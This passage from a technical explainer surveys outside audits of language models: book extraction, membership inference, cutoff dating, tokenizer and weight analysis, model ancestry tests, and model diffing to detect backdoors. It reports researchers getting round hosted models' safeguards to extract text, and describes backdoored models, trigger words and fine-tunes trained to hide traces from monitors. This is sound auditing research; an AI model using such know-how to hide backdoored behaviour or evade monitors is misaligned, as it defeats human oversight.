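p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the passage. Even if the model gives each token a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In ordinary prose, several words could often come next, so p is usually far lower for a passage the model hasn't memorised.

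In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

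Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. In a random sample of passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6%. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. The team could generate an almost perfect copy of the latter from its first few words. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data, had left almost no trace:

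| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Each figure is the share of a book that falls within passages reaching the stated probability. All three models trained on Books3, so the low figures for *Sandman Slim* show that failing to extract a book is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data.

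To check for false positives, the team tested Llama models on books published after their training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced. The team also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce a few passages from one copyrighted book, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. Extracting a passage therefore shows that a model trained on those words, but they may have come from another source.

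Hosted models are harder to test because they have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text and don't return the probabilities that the tests need. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues nevertheless got the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to output training text. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they checked the output against a large collection of similar text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

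Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four hosted models. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got round their safeguards. The team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These were the best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

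| Hosted model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they had memorised. Results for other books were mostly much lower. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and failed.

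GPT-4.1's 4% is low mainly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, although it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Starting from other chapters could also produce different memorised text. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 continued the story with the right characters and events but reproduced no passage long enough to count. Reproducing a book's plot is much weaker evidence of training on its text, since reviews and summaries also contain the plot.

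A dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) centers on how long a match has to be. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on some books, tested them on 81 others, and reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words. Each fine-tuned model had 100 attempts at every excerpt, with a detailed summary of the excerpt in the prompt. These attempts produce about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so phrases such as "two cups on the table" will match by chance, and the summary may reveal others.

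The study removed phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but it didn't run the same test on books the models couldn't have seen. Cooper co-wrote both of the earlier studies of book extraction and so is not a neutral party, but the missing control is a serious gap. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real extraction and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal much more.

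### Testing for text that a model can't recite

Membership inference tries to detect whether a text was in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest tests assume that a model finds text from its training less surprising than new text. Clichés and repetitive passages are also unsurprising, so one method allows for them by dividing the surprisal by the text's size after compression with the program zlib:

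score = −log P(text) / compressed size

A low score suggests the text was in the training data. These tests need the probability of every token in the text, so they suit open-weight models much better than hosted ones.

Early studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. But many used old documents as training texts and recent ones as unseen texts. *SoK* (2024) examined six such datasets and found that a simple classifier could distinguish the two groups by their words, without using the language model. A high score might therefore mean only that a test was detecting older writing.

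With better-matched texts, many tests did little better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. Developers train models on huge datasets, often showing them each text only once, so a single text may leave little trace. New texts also share many phrases with training texts, which makes the two harder to tell apart. If an article quotes a speech that appears in the training data a thousand times, it isn't clear that the article should count as new.

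Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 small models on random subsets of a large dataset. For any text, they could then check whether the target model more closely resembled the models that had trained on it or those that hadn't. Under normal training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked better when training data was repeated, with the AUC rising from 0.62 to 0.74 when one model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

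The team used 128 copies of a model in most of its tests, and no outsider could afford to train that many copies of a leading hosted model. The results therefore suggest that cheaper methods won't do much better. The team also found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and how easily the model reproduced it, so neither method can replace the other.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting training text on Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched training texts and new texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, so the matching worked. The best methods, including the simple zlib score, had an average AUC of 0.68. The zlib score's AUC was 0.59 for text from the main stage of training and 0.78 for text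 from a later stage that included curated mathematics problems.

When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular newspaper will rarely have a well-matched set of articles that the model definitely didn't train on. Without one, even a strong result may reflect differences between the articles rather than the model's training.

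### Dating the training data

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Outsiders can estimate it by asking about events from successive months and noting when the correct answers stop. If a model without web search can give the result of an event it couldn't have guessed, and the prompt doesn't reveal that result, its training data must include text written after the event. The cutoff can't be later than the model's release date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, unless the weights change after release.

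The cutoff that a developer reports is less reliable. According to *Pitfalls*, models may contain information about events up to a few months after it. Asking the model can't confirm the cutoff, because the model may have been trained, or instructed in its system prompt, to give a particular answer. One model said it had no information about anything from November 2023 onwards, which matched its reported cutoff.

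A wrong answer is also poor evidence of an early cutoff. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. When asked about the merged units without mention of the reform, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. But most of the models that had learned about the reform used the new map only when the question named it, so they would look outdated on a test that didn't. This is possibly because far more has been written about the old map.

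Fine-tuning can hide recent knowledge as well. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models, whose training data ends around 2023, about recurring events such as contests for a title. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused to answer 54% of the questions and named the current holder in only 25%. An auditor who assumed every refusal meant ignorance would date the models' training data too early.

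## What the files show before the model is run

Without running an open-weight model, an outsider can learn its exact size from the downloaded files, and can often learn something about its training data and the models it was derived from.

### Reading one release

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is a useful example because outsiders have examined its files closely. Its configuration file lists 36 layers, a hidden dimension of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Each layer has 128 experts, and the model uses four of them for each token. Together with a few other entries, such as the size of the attention heads, this is enough to work out the parameter count:

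| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.2 billion |
| Attention | 36 layers × 2,880 × 64 × (64 + 8 + 8 + 64) | 1.0 billion |
| Experts | 36 layers × 128 × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 114.7 billion |
| **Total** | | **116.8 billion** |

The model's name rounds its total parameter count up to 120 billion. For each token, the model uses only four experts per layer, the attention matrices and the output matrix, which together have about 5.1 billion parameters. The download size is a worse guide to the total because OpenAI stored the experts' weights at little more than four bits each. Anyone who assumed the usual 16 bits would estimate about 33 billion parameters.

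The chat template, which formats conversations for the model, adds a system message that identifies gpt-oss as ChatGPT, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and sets the reasoning effort to medium unless the caller chooses low or high. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the model for this variable effort. The template also describes two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and provides a format for any others the caller adds. When the user asks a new question, the template removes the reasoning behind earlier answers. But a template only shows which formats the developer planned for, and whoever runs the model can replace it.

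### What the order of merges records

OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, the usual method for language models. The method starts with single bytes, which for English text are single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges them into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary is large enough. Take a tiny corpus that contains "the" six times, "hen" three times and "her" twice:

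| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 6 | the |
| 3 | he + n | 3 | hen |
| 4 | he + r | 2 | her |

The tokenizer file lists the merges in this order because the software has to apply them to new text in the same order. The file doesn't include the counts, but a reader who has never seen the corpus can still tell that "the" was at least as common in it as "hen".

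Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this to estimate what kinds of text a tokenizer's corpus contained. Suppose the corpus was a mixture of English and computer code, with English making up a share α. In samples of each, three pairs occur this many times per thousand characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| h + e | 24 | 4 |
| space + space | 0 | 36 |
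| i + n | 20 | 8 |

If the first merge was h + e, that pair must have been at least as common as two spaces, so 24α + 4(1 − α) ≥ 36(1 − α), and α, the share of English, is at least 57%. If the second merge was two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common as i + n, so 36(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 8(1 − α), and α is at most 58%. Together, the two merges place α between 57% and 58%.

With more categories, every merge gives a set of constraints of the form

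Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i, and cᵢ(m) is how often m, the pair the tokenizer merged at this step, appears in a sample of that category. The pair p can be any other pair available at the time. Since the samples differ from the real corpus, usually no set of shares satisfies every constraint. The method therefore allows violations and uses a linear program to find the shares that minimize their total.

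Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. Converted from the squared errors they report, the typical error in each share, in percentage points, was:

| Mixture of five categories | Their method | Best simpler method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 0.02 | 9 | 20 |
| Programming languages | 0.06 | 5 | 20 |
| Kinds of English text, such as books and web pages | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

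Commercial tokenizers are harder to analyse because outsiders have no sample from the developer's own sources. When the team used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Estimates with an error of that size can still distinguish a multilingual corpus from an English one.

Companies often publish the tokenizers of hosted models so that customers can estimate costs, so the method also works for some models whose weights are secret. The team estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on text that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on text that was 39% non-English. For the tokenizer that Claude 1 and 2 apparently shared, the estimates were about 58% code and less than 4% non-English text. Anthropic didn't publish Claude 3's tokenizer.

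Merge lists can also reveal copying. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are identical to GPT-3.5's, and Meta added another 27,744, mostly for other languages and code.

### Tokens that the model rarely saw

All these estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller collection of text, and may reuse the tokenizer for years. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first Llama model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of its tokenizer's training data, and they suspect that Meta used different data for the two. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one OpenAI made for GPT-4o, so its merges reveal little about the text used to train gpt-oss.

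The token vectors are better evidence of the model's own training data. Each token has an input vector, its row in the embedding table, and an output vector, its row in the output matrix. Some models use one table for both. An input vector receives useful updates only when its token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, the vector stays close to its small random starting value, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero at every step.

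Every training step changes the output vectors, because it lowers the scores of all the incorrect tokens. Training only ever lowers the score of a token that is never the right answer, so the output vectors of such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these two effects into a search. If a model has separate input vectors, they look for unusually short ones. If it uses one table for both purposes, they average the vectors u of tokens known to be unused and calculate each token's cosine distance from this average:

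distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e is the token's vector, and a distance near zero means it points in nearly the same direction as the unused tokens' vectors. These calculations need only the weights. To confirm the results, Land and Bartolo ran the model on the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using prompts that would make it repeat any ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

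The researchers could check the method on Ai2's OLMo because its training data is public. The vectors reflected how often a token had appeared in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When the researchers tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, they found 191 that the model couldn't repeat. The search that needed less compute had already found 175 of them.

In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J, which reuses that tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. Results from two other models suggest that the problem comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained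 tokens, while OLMo, which reused that tokenizer with different training data, had 178.

### What the gpt-oss vectors revealed

OpenAI says only that gpt-oss trained on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every vector in the model's embedding table. About 936 had lengths around 2, while the longest exceeded 200. Almost all of the short vectors belonged to reserved tokens or to bytes that rarely or never occur as separate tokens in ordinary text, so the model had probably never seen these tokens in training.

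Many of the longest vectors for tokens outside the basic English character set belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. Their presence in the vocabulary only shows that they were common in the tokenizer's corpus. GPT-5, a hosted model, uses the same vocabulary, so Finke could use the public weights to choose tokens for testing it.

In the test, GPT-5 had to translate about 50 of these phrases, four times each. It receives each phrase as a single number, without its characters, so it can't use familiar parts to work out the meaning. It translated 18 phrases correctly every time and failed every time on 19 others. Claude 4 translated them all, presumably because its tokenizer splits them into more common pieces.

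The successes are good evidence that the phrases occurred somewhere in GPT-5's training data, but they don't show that OpenAI trained it on the websites. Phrases that the models recognised tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), where some appear in lists of words for moderators to block. The failures suggest that other phrases were common in the tokenizer's corpus but rare or absent in the later training data.

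The vector lengths are weaker evidence. A commenter pointed out that many factors affect them, and that the argument about short vectors assumes a particular kind of weight decay. Finke also had no firm explanation for why such obscure phrases had long vectors. The case that the phrases were in the training data rests on the translations, which required running the models.

### Comparing weights when the order is arbitrary

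Weights can also show whether one model descends from another. Researchers can't simply compare every number, because the same computation can appear in more than one arrangement. In many current models, the feed-forward part of a layer computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the input vector, σ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. If two units swap places in all three matrices, the output stays the same.

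Because the order of a model's units is arbitrary, their positions can be used to test statistically whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Two models that start from separate random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their positions, so a fine-tuned model's units still line up with those of its base model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each hidden unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, so that every unit has exactly one partner. They then check whether partners have the same position, using Spearman's rank correlation:

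r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner. Suppose there are five units, the first three match in order and the last two have swapped. Then Σ dᵢ² = 2 and r = 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders agree at least this well, so p = 4%. A real layer has thousands of units, and the test combines the p-values of all layers, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence.

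The null hypothesis is that the models come from independent random starting weights. The p-value is exact under assumptions that ordinary training satisfies, whatever data the models trained on. The team tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B design and identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 had. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2 70B.

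A model's outputs are a worse guide to its ancestry than its weights. By one measure, the predictions of Code Llama and its base model, Llama 2, differed more than those of two independently trained models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that models with the same training data but no shared weights overlapped more in their likely next tokens (0.48) than fine-tunes did with their base models (0.39).

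The independence test avoids this confusion because shared training data doesn't affect its result. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly found no relationship between them. For the same reason, the test can't detect distillation into a model that starts from random weights.

The basic test needs two models of the same design whose units are still in their original order. A second version matches units twice, through G and through U, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It works across different designs and doesn't need the original order, but its p-values aren't guaranteed to be exact. It still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the team had retrained any one of its feed-forward parts from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to create two smaller models.

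### Error rates of a newer fingerprint

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, introduced a method called MDIR, which can start from the embedding tables alone. It takes the tokens that two models have in common and finds the rotation that best turns one model's vectors into the other's. For related models, hardly any rotation is necessary, so the numbers on the diagonal of the rotation matrix are large. If they add up to c, the p-value is roughly

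p ≈ n! × exp(−c² / 2)

where n is the hidden dimension. The factor n! allows for every possible reordering of the dimensions. With n = 896, c has to exceed about 102 before the evidence counts at all.

The February 2026 version of the paper compares MDIR with four other methods on a benchmark called LeaFBench:

| What the method compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
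|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| Internal activity (REEF) | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Products of weight matrices (HuRef) | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Standard deviations of attention matrices | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Rotation between weight matrices (MDIR) | 100% | 100% |

The first two methods require running the model. REEF's weakness is probably that unrelated models develop similar internal activity. REEF treats similarity scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, corrected a bias in REEF's similarity measure and still found scores of 0.61 to 0.80 for seven unrelated models.

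MDIR can fail despite its perfect score. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer, reset its embedding table to zeros and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the embedding test missed the relationship. After 12 billion tokens, c was 326 and the p-value had fallen to 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Even a p-value this small establishes only that two models are related, not which came first or whether both descend from a third.

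### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of having built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the group's paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, described how simple their evidence was. Each layer has four attention matrices, known as Q, K, V and O. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gives four sequences with one value per layer, and correlated Pangu's sequences with Qwen's:

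| Matrix | Q | K | V | O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.927 |

Across twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that the pattern remained in Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly converted from an ordinary one. It concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5-14B in the same way.

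Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Decoder, which also reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

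The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's released code. Zhang (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that it still contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. The lab, quoted in Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which Huawei accepts, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

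The correlation is harder to judge. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the comparison reduces billions of weights to four lists of 48 numbers. Unlike the independence test, it doesn't include a calculation of how often unrelated models would match this well. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the same statistic on other models. At scores around 0.92, it couldn't reliably distinguish pairs of independently trained models from pairs of different-sized models in the same series. Neither kind of pair shares a base model, so a score of 0.927 can't establish that Pangu and Qwen do.

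The statistic did much better on LeaFBench, which suggests that its reliability depends on which models are compared. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who compared a new model with 50 unrelated ones would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one false match, if the errors were independent.

The correlation justified an investigation, but it didn't prove that Huawei had copied Qwen, much less that it had knowingly falsified its technical report, as Yoon and colleagues also alleged. For better evidence, anyone could apply a test with p-values to the published weights. Huawei could also release an early checkpoint, which would help because the fingerprint of the starting weights lasts through training, according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026).

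### What the files leave out

Ancestry tests work because they are insensitive to most of the changes that later training makes. Yoon and colleagues found almost the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and in two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. The fingerprint therefore misses the differences that would matter to someone choosing between the three. A fine-tune with a backdoor would also normally pass as a genuine descendant of its base model.

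The other files have similar gaps. A chat template can describe a Python tool without showing what code the model will write with it. A token for a gambling website in the vocabulary doesn't show whether the model would recommend gambling. Refusals, concealed objectives and responses to triggers depend on how billions of weights act together on a particular input. If the base model is also available, an outsider can at least identify which weights changed in later training.

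## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Most of what a fine-tuned model's weights encode, such as grammar and general knowledge, comes from its base model. An auditor who examines only the fine-tuned model has to separate any hidden behavior from this inherited material, so researchers look only at what changed between the two models. This approach, called model diffing, can compare the models' weights, internal activity or outputs. It doesn't require the training data or a guess about what fine-tuning added.

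### The strongest changes in the weights

In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part. Zhong and Raghunathan begin with these matrices in *Watch the Weights* (2025). They calculate the weight difference ΔW for each matrix and split it into rank-one patterns, the same decomposition that revealed the width of hosted models:

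ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, uᵢ is the direction that the fine-tuned layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs, and the singular value σᵢ measures how strong the effect is. If m is the layer's internal activity, fine-tuning has changed its output by

ΔWm = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · m) uᵢ

Suppose a layer has two internal units and ΔW has a single pattern with v = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. If both units have activity 1, v · m is 1.4 and the layer adds an extra 7u to the residual stream. If their activities are 0.8 and −0.6, v · m is zero and the layer behaves as it did before fine-tuning. If the fine-tune taught the model to bring up whales, u should point in a direction that makes words about whales more likely.

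Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and use them to monitor a running model. For every token, they measure the cosine similarity between the model's activity and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary conversations. If a new input produces a value outside the range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

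The monitor raises false alarms less often as it processes more conversations. Among n ordinary conversations in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 conversations.

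The researchers tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false-alarm rates below 1%. It flagged 67% for the ninth, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. The monitor also flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter put to a model fine-tuned to forget the books. For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of questions on those topics.

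However, the monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. To find the behaviour earlier, an auditor has to work out what the directions mean.

### Turning directions into words

The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a vector h from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step to it, skipping all the layers in between:

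logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling applied before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method's weakness is that later layers may rotate and mix the information before it reaches the output, so the same direction can have different meanings in layer 10 and at the end.

The toy model from the discussion of width shows the problem. In its output matrix, Canberra has the row (2, 0), Sydney (1, 1) and Hobart (−1, 2). For the direction (0, 1), the logit lens gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, so Hobart comes first. But if the remaining layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), the scores become 2, 1 and −1, and the direction promotes Canberra instead.

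In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for these layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each entry of one vector affects each entry of another. For layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t, the same and all later positions t′, and 1,000 varied prompts. The lens then applies this matrix before the last step:

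J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

In the toy example, J_ℓ would swap the two entries of the vector, and the lens would correctly return Canberra. Averaging over many prompts matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that context. The J-lens is only a linear approximation. It can name only single-token concepts, and its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly unreadable. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that the averaged matrix approximates the best possible linear readout, with errors that depend partly on how non-linear the later layers are.

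The J++-lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, reduces the noise. It sorts the activity in each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using weights derived from test questions with a known intermediate step. For example, when asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model should represent "heart" before it answers. The J++-lens also changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers, a technique that *R-lens* uses to get clearer results from early layers.

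Fitting these lenses takes many passes through the model, but researchers only need to fit them once per base model and can then reuse them on all of its fine-tunes. The *Jacobian Lens* download page has some ready-to-use lenses.

### Activity on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in how a model processes text that has nothing to do with its training. The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), looks for this trace. It runs the base model and the fine-tune on the same 10,000 pieces of web text and compares their residual streams in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, it calculates

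δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tune − hⱼ in the base model)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one text and leaves the shift that occurs on nearly all texts. The researchers turn δⱼ into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. They also add a multiple of δⱼ to the residual stream while the fine-tuned model generates text, which exaggerates what it learned. One of their models had been fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, but this gave it a preference for cats. When they added δⱼ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer began with "a cozy cat coffee".

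To test how useful this is, the team gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. There were 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 typically meant that the agent had identified the general topic:

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
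|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, but 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the input. The researchers tested this explanation in three models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along δⱼ with the base model's. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

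### Tokens that become more likely

*Diff Mining* compares only the models' outputs. For each token v in a given context, it calculates the change in the logit:

Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tune − logit of v in the base model

A model fine-tuned on text about whales might raise the logit of "whale" from −6 to −3 after "The capital of Australia is". The word would still almost never appear in the answer, but its logit change would be among the largest in the vocabulary.

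The method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most at each position, and counts how often each token appears across the lists. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the average token appears about 23 times in the 30,000 lists, so one that appears thousands of times stands out. The two models must share a tokenizer. The auditor doesn't need access to their internals, but API limits on logprobs usually restrict the method to open-weight models.

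The researchers applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The highest-ranked tokens were mostly forms of "AI", followed closely by "Kotlin" and "chocolate". The model believed that reward models penalise a feature of the Kotlin programming language and favour recipes with chocolate. The researchers could match tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they had a list of the beliefs, which a real auditor would not have. For example, the names of several metals ranked high because the model believed that reward models favour giving an element's atomic number in brackets, which would be hard to guess from the word "copper".

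The results also depend on the choice of reference texts. Tokens for colours appeared only when the texts included other languages, because the related belief was about answers in Spanish. A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, it separated the two topics fairly well. It also found a group of mostly capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings in the synthetic training documents.

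### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

These results are hard to compare because each team used different models and measures of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three kinds of comparison on the same fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. It took the directions from *Watch the Weights* but translated them into tokens instead of using them as a monitor.

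Researchers built five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, giving six models. They then trained a second version of each model to leave as little trace as possible on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

Each direction gives a ranking of the vocabulary, which has 72,558 entries after the team removed numbers and non-Latin text and merged variants of the same word. A token's rank in a layer, r_ℓ, is its best rank for any direction in that layer. The team combined layers 8 to 31 with the formula

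score = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

and ranked all the tokens by this score. The formula rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that ranks first in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores only 0.04.

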